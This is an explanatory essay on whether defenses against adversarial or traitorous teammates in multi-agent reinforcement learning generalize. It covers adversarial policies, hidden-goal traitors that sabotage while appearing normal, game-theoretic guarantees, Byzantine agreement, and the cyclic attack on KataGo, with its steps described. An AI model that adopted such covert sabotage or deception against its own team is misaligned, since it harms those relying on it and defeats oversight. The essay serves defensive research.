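# Do Defenses Against Adversarial Teammates Generalize to New Deceptive Strategies?

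## What is an adversarial teammate, and how is a defense tested?

An adversarial teammate, or traitor, is a member of a supposedly cooperative team that acts against the team's goal, openly or in secret. The team might be warehouse robots, units in a video game, or software agents sharing a programming job. Machine-learning researchers study such teammates because a single one can impair a team whose members have learned to rely on one another. Most of the defenses they have built train the team against attackers until it can cope with them. It is much less clear whether this training also protects against attackers the team has never met, especially ones that hide their intent. This is partly because an "unseen" attacker can mean anything from a rerun of an old one to a new kind of sabotage.

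### Policies, games and best responses

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over time shifts toward actions that bring more reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which a policy gives each available action a probability. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

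With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. In each state, every player picks an action, their combined actions and chance determine the next state, and each player receives its own reward. A two-player game is written M = (S, (A₁, A₂), T, (R₁, R₂)), where S is the set of states, A₁ and A₂ are the players' action sets, T is the transition rule, and R₁ and R₂ are the players' rewards. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

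In a cooperative team, all members receive the same reward, and each sees only part of the state. This setting is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, written as G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, P, O, R, γ). It has N agents, a state set S, an action set Aᵢ and an observation set Ωᵢ for each agent, transition probabilities P, observation probabilities O, a single reward R and a discount factor γ. Each agent must decide from its own history of observations and actions. An adversarial teammate can exploit this partial view because the others see only some of its behavior.

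In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies of itself, often including older copies. A best response is the policy that scores highest when the other players' policies are fixed. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent scores against it than in equilibrium play, where no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

The defender (the "victim" in many papers) is the agent or team whose robustness is in question. Once the defender's policy stops changing, it becomes part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies*. This makes it easier to look for a best response to the defender. Garrido-Merchán (2026) adds in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this approach works for frozen opponents but fails when everyone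 is learning at once. Developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a policy once they have validated it, which helps the attacker.

An adversarial policy is trained to make one particular defender fail, and it is often weak against everyone else. Adversarial training exposes the defender to attackers during training so that it learns to resist them. The usual aim is a max-min policy, one whose worst-case result is as good as possible. In cooperative games, an adversary can lower the shared score just by wrecking the task, which teaches its partner nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this problem, which it calls self-sabotage.

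### Four kinds of bad partner

An open opponent is one that everyone knows is on the other side. Gleave and colleagues studied such opponents in games where simulated humanoids wrestle or try to run past one another. An open opponent can surprise the defender with its plans, but it can't betray the defender's trust, because the defender never trusted it. Much of the best evidence on adversarial policies comes from games like these, so it applies only indirectly to adversarial teammates.

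An incompetent partner shares the team's goal but plays badly. Ad hoc teamwork, the study of cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination, already deals with such partners. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) observe in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* that the field has almost always assumed full cooperation, and that an agent may have to treat an adversary differently from a low-skill partner. Extra time and help make sense for a low-skill partner but give an adversary more chances to do damage.

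A faulty partner has broken down, perhaps with a dead sensor or a sticking wheel, and there is no goal behind what it does. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* prepares teams for this by injecting targeted failures during training. Other work groups faults with attacks. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) use the term Byzantine failure for any case in which the remaining agents know neither which ally has gone wrong nor what it will do next. The shared term is convenient, but it hides an important difference: an attacker can adjust to the defense and act when it will do the most damage, while a fault cannot.

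A true traitor has a hostile goal and hides it. Game theorists model this with a hidden type, a private goal that the other players can only infer from behavior. Li and colleagues use two types, loyal and adversarial, which are fixed at the start of each episode. The loyal agents update their beliefs about one another as they observe behavior. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, use a continuum of types from 0 to 1. Type 0 wants the team to succeed, type 1 wants the team's score to be as low as possible, and the types between have other private aims. They use a continuum because a defense built for the worst case can work poorly against a traitor with a different goal.

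A traitor does less damage when it tries to hide. In one of Kazari and Dán's StarCraft II scenarios, an undefended team of five won none of its battles when one member only minimized the team's reward. The team won 10% when the traitor also tried to look normal, and 38% when it put still more weight on looking normal. Defenses against hidden attackers are nonetheless the less developed part of the field. According to *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), earlier work on robust teams mostly starts from an explicit attack model and leaves open how a team should learn when it already has compromised members it cannot identify.

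### When a strategy is deceptive, and when it is new

A strategy is deceptive if an agent chooses it to produce a false belief in the others. Applying this definition to a neural network doesn't require assuming that the network intends anything. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require only that a system systematically cause false beliefs to promote some outcome other than the truth. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, break the process into steps. The deceiver sends a signal, which may be an action or a sentence. The receiver forms a belief that differs from the deceiver's own, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits the deceiver.

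The same survey lists signs that distinguish deception from a mistake that happens to benefit the agent. Deceptive behavior becomes more likely as its benefit to the agent grows, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it works through the receiver's beliefs. For example, a robot that is slow everywhere probably has a bad motor, but there is reason to suspect deception if it is slow only when its partners are waiting for it.

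Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving someone requires creating a false belief or whether preventing a true one is enough (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The difference is small in teams, because members usually start out assuming that everyone is loyal, and a traitor that merely avoids notice maintains that false belief.

An attack can depend on what the defender observes without being deceptive in this sense. In one game that Gleave and colleagues studied, a runner must get past a blocker. Their trained blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of games by lying on the ground in contorted positions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, which shows that the attack depended on what the runner saw. But the blocker was openly hostile, and its postures seem to have disrupted the runner's policy rather than planted any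 particular belief. Success against this kind of attack may therefore be weak evidence that a defense works against deception.

Attackers can be new to different degrees. The smallest change is a new run with the same training method and goal but different random numbers. An attacker may also come from a new method or pursue a new goal, such as doing moderate harm while looking normal. A new kind of behavior matters most here, and none of the other changes guarantees it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the same early, half-trained attacker separately against two different defended Go programs. In one run, the attacker learned a new exploit that makes the program give away two stones for no good reason. In the other, it learned a variant of the known "cyclic" attack, in which the program fails to protect a ring-shaped group of its own stones.

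### Three tests, in rising order of difficulty

J(π, ρ) is the team's average score when the defenders follow policy π and the attacker follows policy ρ. A known-attack test measures J for the attackers used in training. A held-out test measures J for attackers that were neither used in training nor trained against the finished defender. In an adaptive test, the evaluator freezes π and then trains or tunes new attackers against it to find the ρ that minimizes J. Papers rarely use these names. Li and colleagues run an adaptive test with what they call a "non-oblivious" adversary, and a held-out test with a "transferred" adversary, which learned its attack on a different team.

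A pass on the known-attack test does not imply a pass on the held-out test, because many policies will beat any given attacker and some of them rely on an accident of how that attacker behaves. Kazari and Dán's StarCraft results contain a clear case. A team trained with an existing method, Generalized Maxmin, won 98% of its battles with no traitor present and 64% against the attacker from its own training. Against one of the attackers that no team in the comparison had trained on, it won 12%. (Kazari and Dán trained those attackers against fixed teammates without specifying whose, so the result is best read as held-out and not as adaptive.)

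A held-out attacker is one the defender has not trained against, while an adaptive attacker has been trained to beat that particular defender. Gleave and colleagues tested their defenders against opponents that moved at random or lay limp, both far outside anything the defenders had practiced on. In the runner-and-blocker game, these opponents won less than 1% of the time, against 86% for the blocker trained against that particular runner. Random movement is a weak held-out test, but the result shows that unfamiliarity alone did not cause the runner's losses. An attacker's win rate can rise just as much when a known attack is adapted to a defense. Tseng and colleagues examined a Go program that had trained on examples of the cyclic attack and never lost to the original attacker. After further training against the defended program, the same attacker won 92% of games.

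An adaptive test can prove that a defense is weak but not that it is strong, since a failed attack may just mean that the search got stuck. In a long training sequence run by Tseng and colleagues, three of the nine attackers did poorly against their assigned defenders. Those defenders looked robust until the final attacker beat them all. Kazari and Dán also found that existing defenses often did worst against attackers built for a different team, not those built for their own. A careful evaluation therefore includes both held-out and adaptive tests.

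Training against a learning adversary can help a defense withstand adaptive tests. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents to share contested resources, then trained selfish defectors against the finished policy. Its measure of exploitation falls toward 1.0 as the defector's advantage disappears. Agents that had trained against a learning adversary scored roughly 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for those that had trained against a fixed one.

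### A worked example with three robots

Three robots, A, B and C, carry heavy loads from a shelf to a truck. Each load needs two robots, and the pairs rotate so that the third can recharge. A trip takes two minutes. The shared reward is the number of loads that reach the truck in an hour, which is 30 if all three robots are loyal. A and B working alone would have to pause to recharge, so they would deliver a load every three minutes, or 20 in an hour.

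Now suppose C is a traitor that tries to make the truck leave half empty. In training, C drops every load it touches. Only the ten trips that A and B make together succeed, so an undefended team delivers 10 loads. A and B then learn to ignore any robot that has dropped two loads. C ruins the second and third trips, and A and B carry on without it. The team delivers 19 loads, one fewer than A and B could have delivered alone, so the defense appears to solve the problem.

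Now a traitor that learned its methods in another warehouse replaces C. It never drops a load, but it deliberately works slowly, so every trip it joins takes eight minutes. The count of dropped loads stays at zero, so the rule never applies, and the team delivers 10 loads, the same number it delivered against the first traitor with no defense. The new traitor has the same goal as the first but behaves differently. Its behavior is also deceptive, because A and B still believe they have a slow colleague, and given that belief it is reasonable for them to wait.

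The designers then train the team against the traitor that takes eight-minute trips, and they add a second rule to ignore any robot after it takes more than five minutes on a trip. They hesitate to set a lower limit because honest robots sometimes need five minutes when an aisle is crowded. The team now delivers 18 loads against the eight-minute traitor. An evaluator then retrains C against both rules, and C learns to take exactly five minutes per trip.

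| Traitor's behavior | Defense | Test | Loads delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traitor | None | Normal performance | 30 |
| Drops every load | None | Baseline | 10 |
| Drops every load | Drop rule | Known-attack | 19 |
| Eight-minute trips | Drop rule | Held-out | 10 |
| Eight-minute trips | Drop rule and time limit | Known-attack | 18 |
| Five-minute trips | Drop rule and time limit | Adaptive | 15 |

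The second rule limited the damage, since 15 loads is better than 10, but A and B would have delivered 20 by leaving C out from the start. If C played a full best response, the total would be even lower, because C can drop one load without penalty and loses nothing by being caught toward the end of the hour.

### Compute, access and the cost of caution

A defense's score against an attacker means little unless we know how much training the attacker received. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the defenders had received. The retrained Go attacker with the 92% win rate used 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense. Under one of Tseng and colleagues' definitions, a defender is more robust the more compute it takes to train an attacker that beats it. By that standard, a defense can be worth having even if it is eventually beaten,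 provided that beating it takes a lot of compute. If an evaluator stops training an attacker early, the attacker's failure is very little evidence that the defense is robust.

An attacker's access to the defender matters as much as its effort. With white-box access, the attacker can read the defender's internal weights and compute which change in input would do the most harm. Tseng and colleagues allowed gray-box access, where the attacker could run the defender's network on any input but could not see inside it. Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers black-box access, which let them only observe the defender's actions, as often as they liked. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) disrupted teams with even less access by tampering with what the agents perceived. Some of their attacks had access only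 to the agents' observations, and others had no access at all. A defense that works only while its workings are secret offers weaker protection than one that withstands an attacker who can study it freely.

The remaining figure is how much the defense lowers performance when nobody attacks. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the adversarial blocker and a normal one, and the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%. In a food-gathering task that Kazari and Dán used, a team trained with Li and colleagues' method reached a normalized score of only 0.59 with no traitor present, against 0.97 for a team with no defense. Kazari and Dán's own method scored 1.00, so a defense need not lower the score, though their training took about two and a half times as long as the undefended team's. For the robots, a three-minute limit would catch the five-minute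 traitor on its first trip, but it would also shut out an honest C the first time an aisle was crowded, and on a shift with no traitor the team would deliver little more than 20 loads instead of about 30.

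## What can game theory guarantee against an opponent never met before?

A defender can beat every attacker an evaluator tries and still lose to the next one, whereas a proof can cover every possible opponent. Game theory has such a proof for two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. The guarantee is much weaker when a neural network has to learn the policy, and weaker still when the defender is a team with a traitor in it. Part of the difficulty with teams comes from the task itself, and training cannot remove that part.

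### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns finite two-player zero-sum games in which each player may choose at random among its strategies. Write v₁(π₁, π₂) for player 1's expected score when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the theorem in this form, with V for the value of the game:

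max_{π₁} min_{π₂} v₁(π₁, π₂) = min_{π₂} max_{π₁} v₁(π₁, π₂) = V

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy first, and player 2 then picks the reply that is worst for player 1. On the right, player 2 commits first. The theorem shows that committing first is no disadvantage when players can randomize. Without randomizing it can be, since a player who always plays rock will lose to paper. In rock-paper-scissors V is 0, and a player secures it by choosing among the three options at random with equal probability.

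The policy that achieves the maximum on the left has an expected score of at least V against any opponent, because V is its expected score against the worst one. This lower bound is the whole guarantee, and it holds whether the opponent is new, has studied the policy for years, or bluffs at every turn. Deception needs no special treatment because the minimum is over all opponent policies, including those that bluff.

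The guarantee also covers only the average score, so an equilibrium player still loses individual games. Equilibrium play does little to exploit bad opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it only ties on average against someone who always plays rock. In a small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium program against a weak learned agent, and the program won about 30% of what a best response could have won.

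For a pair of policies, exploitability is the average amount by which the two players fall short of the value of the game when each faces a best response. In a zero-sum game the two values cancel out, which leaves

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [max_{π₁′} v₁(π₁′, π₂) + max_{π₂′} v₂(π₁, π₂′)]

So an evaluator who has an exact best response to each policy can compute exploitability without knowing V. The result is zero only if the two policies form an equilibrium.

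### Rock-paper-scissors, one strategy at a time

In most games nobody can list every strategy, so the double-oracle method builds a list gradually. Each player starts with a small population of strategies. The method finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies, then searches the full game for a best response to the resulting mixture and adds it to the population. It repeats this until every best response it finds is already in the population.

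Suppose both players start with rock alone, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| Population | Mixture the method chooses | Best response | Exploitability | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing beats it | 0 | 0 |

Adding paper to a population that contains only rock makes the player no safer. Paper never loses when rock and paper are the only options, so the method always plays it, and scissors then wins every time. Exploitability falls to 0 only when scissors is added, even though the population already covered two thirds of the game's strategies. A defender trained against most of the possible attacks may therefore be as easy to beat as one trained against a single attack.

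The last column shows that partial coverage can help a player who hedges. A player limited to rock and paper who plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest loses an average of only 1/3 per game against either paper or scissors. But the restricted game gives no reason to hedge, because rock is useful only against scissors. To find the better mixture, the method has to test it against strategies outside the population.

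Adding strategies can even increase exploitability. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a three-strategy game in which exploitability rises from 1 to 2 after the double-oracle method adds its second strategy. (They sum over both players, so their figures are twice these.) Their alternative looks for the safest mixture of the existing strategies against an opponent who can use any strategy in the full game. This lowers exploitability to 2/3 in the same game, and they prove that, with exact calculations, exploitability never rises from one round to the next.

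Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study rules that choose the mixture using only results among strategies already in the population. For any such rule and any number N, they prove that there is a game with N strategies in which the process either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first, even though the equilibrium can be simple. In some of these games with 100 strategies, the rule needs all 99 additions, if it finishes at all, while a better choice of mixtures would need only three. Making that better choice requires knowledge of the full game, which a designer facing unknown attackers doesn't have. These are worst cases built to defeat particular rules, and in many games the double-oracle method finishes early. But a designer usually can't tell in advance which kind of game the defender is in.

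### Learned best responses and self-play

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a double-oracle method that uses neural networks in place of simple strategies. The population starts with one policy that acts at random. In each round, reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the current mixture of policies. Simulated matches then fill in a table of how every policy scores against every other, and a solver computes a new mixture from it. Because new policies can overfit to the opponents an equilibrium happens to use, Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy in the population a small minimum share of the mixture.

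Self-play trains each new policy against the latest one. This works well in games where beating the latest policy implies beating all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls such games transitive and proves that every game of the kind it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, a gain against some opponents is always a loss against others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, self-play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each policy beats its predecessor, so recent results would look like steady progress, but the player is no harder to beat than it was at the start.

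A designer can't rule out cycles from the policies collected so far. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a policy that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, a designer who has seen only rock and paper might reasonably delete rock, and would then have nothing that beats scissors.

Self-play can also stall at a local equilibrium, where no small change to either player's policy would help that player, although a large one would. This can happen because reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suggest that adversarial training may just move the defender from one local equilibrium to another, where it resists the attacker it trained against but not a different one. If so, even a defender that has completely solved its training problem could have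 a serious weakness.

### What the guarantee loses in practice

PSRO inherits the double-oracle guarantee only if its best responses are exact, and learned best responses are not exact. A search for an opponent's weaknesses can fail even when they exist. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the agent but never learned to beat later ones. They think it failed because it had no wins to learn from. Yet the finished agent was far from perfect, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

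In Go, the agent won every game against two established programs, but an attacker learned to exploit how it handled scoring at the end of the game. Giving the agent more time to search made the exploit take longer to find but did not prevent it. Any attacker that plays legally, whether it learns or follows a hand-written rule, can provide a lower bound on exploitability.

The network must also be able to represent the equilibrium. Many games require exact randomization that depends on small details of the situation, and a network that treats two different situations as the same must act the same way in both. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, had a smaller problem of this kind. Its output layer gave every legal move some probability, including obvious blunders, so Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues had to add steps that removed the least likely moves (*Mastering the Game of Stratego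 with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

Larger games make both problems worse and harder to detect. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. This is infeasible for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so nobody can calculate how far a policy for that game is from equilibrium.

### Poker and Stratego

Two-player limit Texas hold'em is just small enough for the full guarantee. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe computing a near-equilibrium policy called Cepheus with a version of counterfactual regret minimization, in which two copies of an algorithm play each other repeatedly. Regret is how much more a player would have won by sticking to the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The algorithm tracks a form of regret for every action at every decision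 point and shifts probability toward actions that would have done better. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the policies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

The computation took 900 core-years. A best response would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game from Cepheus. Someone who played that best response for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of ending up behind. Bowling and colleagues could measure this because an efficient way to calculate an exact best response had become available in 2011.

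That method also showed that match results are a poor guide to the worst case. A program from 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than its 2008 predecessor, 19 thousandths of a big blind per game compared with 22, but it was much easier to exploit. Against a best response, it would have lost 441 thousandths per game, compared with 267 for the older program.

No-limit programs of the time were easier to exploit. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs from that game's annual computer competition against a simple attacker that tracked the probability of each hand the program might hold and looked one action ahead. The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another, but the attacker won several big blinds per hand from the programs it faced. Folding every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds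 per hand, so each of those programs would have lost less by always folding. Most of the weakness that Lisý and Bowling found came from treating groups of similar hands as identical, which made the programs' policies too coarse to represent the equilibrium. Better no-limit programs have since beaten professional players.

Stratego is even harder, because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and the game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. DeepNash trained by self-play, with a correction to prevent cycling. The correction temporarily changes the rewards to penalize each player for moving away from a reference policy, which helps learning settle on a single policy. That policy becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. In small games, this provably leads to an equilibrium. In Stratego, estimating a best response during training would have taken too much computation, so Perolat and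 colleagues judged DeepNash by its match results. It won 84% of 50 ranked games against strong human players and at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs, none of which it had trained against.

Ataraxos, a later Stratego program, faced a tougher test. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) arranged 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. They told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, so he had time to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The match resembled an adaptive test, but 20 games gave Niemeijer far less experience than a learning attacker gets from millions of steps.

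How well part of Ataraxos works also depends on the opponent. To choose a move, it predicts the opponent's hidden pieces using a network trained only on its own self-play games. Those predictions could be wrong against an opponent with a very different style. Sokota and colleagues used a standard training technique to help the network handle unfamiliar positions, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

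Both games are encouraging cases because they are full of deception. In one Stratego match, DeepNash chased an opponent's high-ranking piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were the strongest piece, and the opponent lost its spy trying to capture the scout. Programs that learn such games by self-play practice against bluffs from the start. But players in these games hide only their cards or pieces and know that they are enemies, while a traitor hides being an enemy.

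### When the defender is a team

With more than two players, or with interests that are only partly opposed, the minimax theorem no longer applies. Different equilibria can then give a player different payoffs, and players who each follow a different equilibrium may do badly. Solvers built to minimize exploitability also typically don't scale to games with many agents, as Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

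The simplest case is a loyal team against one known adversary. Suppose two robots each choose the left or right corridor, and a saboteur blocks one of the two. The robots deliver their load only if they choose the same corridor and it is open. If each flips its own coin, they choose the same corridor half the time, and that corridor is open half of those times, so they succeed in 1/4 of attempts. No other way of randomizing independently does better in the worst case. If the saboteur had to reveal its policy first, the robots could succeed at least half the time by going together to the corridor it blocked less often. So the two sides of von Neumann's equation are unequal here, at 1/4 and 1/2.

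The gap arises because two robots that randomize separately can't produce every joint mixture that a single player could. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied this situation in 1997 and called its solution a team-maxmin equilibrium. The team members choose the independent policies with the best worst-case result, and the adversary plays a best response. For two team members with policies x₁ and x₂ and an adversary with policy y, the team can guarantee

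max_{x₁, x₂} min_y u(x₁, x₂, y)

where u is the team's expected score. This still holds against an adversary that nobody has met, as long as every loyal member plays its assigned part. But the guaranteed score may be lower than a single player in control of both robots could secure, and in general it is hard to compute.

A shared secret closes the gap, because if both robots can see the same coin flip and the saboteur can't, they always choose the same corridor and succeed half the time. But if the saboteur is a member of the team and also sees the coin, it blocks the corridor they choose every time. The success rate then falls to 0, below what the robots would have achieved with separate coins. Shared plans, signals and conventions that help a team coordinate against an outsider all carry this risk, because a traitor can use them to predict what the team will do.

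The loyal members usually don't know who the traitor is, either. Each needs a policy that works whichever of the others is disloyal, so the worst case covers both the traitor's identity and its behavior. Bayesian training instead averages over beliefs about who is loyal, which can reduce needless caution but gives up the strict worst-case guarantee. In the warehouse, robots A and B can exclude C from the start only if they already know that C is the traitor. Otherwise they have to infer it from events, and C can make those events ambiguous. Suppose loads fall only when A and C travel together. B isn't there to see what happens, so it can't tell which of them is the saboteur.

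Some limits remain even when everyone knows who the traitor is. If the warehouse had only two robots, one of them a traitor, no load would reach the truck unless the traitor allowed it. Every policy for the loyal robot, even one that never moves, would have a worst-case score of 0, so every policy would count as max-min and the criterion would not help the designer choose between them. To get a useful guarantee, the designer has to assume some limit on what the partner does, for example that it sabotages only some trips. The guarantee then covers only partners that stay within that limit.

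### Agreement despite arbitrary faults

Computer scientists have a guarantee for groups with hidden traitors that doesn't depend on what the traitors do. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem in 1982 as one of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. A system with Byzantine fault tolerance keeps working correctly when up to f of its members behave arbitrarily, including by lying, staying silent or telling different members different things. The proof covers any such behavior, so designers don't have to collect examples of attacks.

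If members exchange unsigned messages and up to f of them may be traitors, agreement requires at least 3f + 1 members, or four when there may be one traitor. To see why three are too few, suppose A sends an order to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. B hears "go" from A, but C reports that A's order was "stop". Either A sent two different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. Since A may be loyal, B has to obey and go. If A did send two different orders, C has to obey for the same reason and stops, so the two loyal members fail to agree.

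A fourth participant, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A ordered, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If A is loyal and one of the others lies, the two honest versions form the majority. If A is the traitor, the other three are all honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. This works if messages arrive on time and everyone knows who sent each one. Under those conditions, unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 participants, because C could no longer invent an order from A.

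A simple majority vote needs only 2f + 1 participants to outvote f traitors if a trusted vote counter collects the answers. If three robots count the boxes in a truck and one lies, the two honest robots report the same number and outvote it. The vote counter reduces the number of participants needed because it stops a traitor from sending different answers to different members.

Either guarantee holds only if there are at most f traitors. Designers often justify a small f by assuming that members fail independently, which is hard to defend when the members are copies of one AI model. Voting also requires honest members to reach the same answer separately. They can do this when counting boxes, but may not when choosing a route or judging whether a colleague is working too slowly. If their votes split, a traitor can decide the result. Teams trained by reinforcement learning mostly face choices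 where honest members may disagree, and calling their traitors "Byzantine" does not make the proof apply.

Even a perfect agreement protocol protects only the team's decision. With a fourth robot in the warehouse, the loyal robots could all agree on an order to stop working with C, but they would still have to carry C's share of the loads.

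## Does training against one attacker protect against the next?

Designers who can't prove that a policy is safe can look for an attacker that beats it, then train the policy until that attacker loses. This usually works against that attacker. Researchers tried this with simulated robots in 2019 and with Go programs between 2022 and 2024, then trained new attackers against the improved defenders. The new attackers won in both cases, although some of those in Go needed a lot of compute or a defender that did little searching.

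### Retraining a simulated runner

Gleave and colleagues attacked defenders that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker played repeatedly against one frozen defender. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

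The reward did not favor playing the game well, so the attacker learned whatever made that particular defender lose. The blocker, for example, won by lying on the ground in contorted positions. In sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the center of the ring instead. One defender fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the defenders' networks and found that the trained attackers pushed it slightly further outside its usual range than opponents that moved at random.

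The obvious defense is to keep training the runner against the blocker that beats it. Gleave and colleagues trained one runner against only the adversarial blocker and another against either that blocker or a normal one, chosen at random for each game. In both cases the adversarial blocker's win rate fell from nearly 90% to around 10%. The runner trained against only the adversarial blocker lost the ability to get past a normal one. The runner with mixed training mostly kept it, although the normal blocker's win rate against that runner rose from 48% to 57%.

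Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both retrained runners. The new blockers won at least as often as the original blocker had, and they also beat the runner that had not been retrained. So the new blockers probably exploited a weakness that existed before retraining and that retraining did not remove.

Retraining did change how the attack worked. The original blocker made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay flat and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign, because the defense seemed to rule out attacks that only confuse the runner and to force the attacker into physical contact. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on one game and one round of retraining, with a runner that was worse than a person at the task. A stronger defender might have fewer weaknesses, or several more rounds of retraining might remove them. Go was a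 good game for testing both ideas.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments. It learns mainly by self-play and uses its neural network to search possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. Its attackers estimated that the December 2023 version was superhuman at 64 visits per move. More visits make it stronger, so an attacker's win rate means little without KataGo's visit count.

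*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. Each attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo with no search, then moved on to a stronger opponent whenever it won often enough.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker, trained with 0.13% of the compute that went into KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while it was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against KataGo with the rule in place, it learned the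 cyclic attack. That attack worked just as well without the rule, so here too the rule had not created the weakness.

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of the same color form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it, which removes the group from the board.

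In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it, which is normally good play, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo can still save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point and removes the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one such game, in which KataGo used 65,536 visits. KataGo had loosely surrounded the inner group by move 98, and its last chance to save the ring came at move 210. The attacker captured the ring at move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

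KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. The original cyclic attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who worked with Wang, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

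### Adding the attack to KataGo's training

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides and learned from the outcome which side had really been winning. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and a few tenths of a percent later, few enough to leave its ordinary play largely unaffected.

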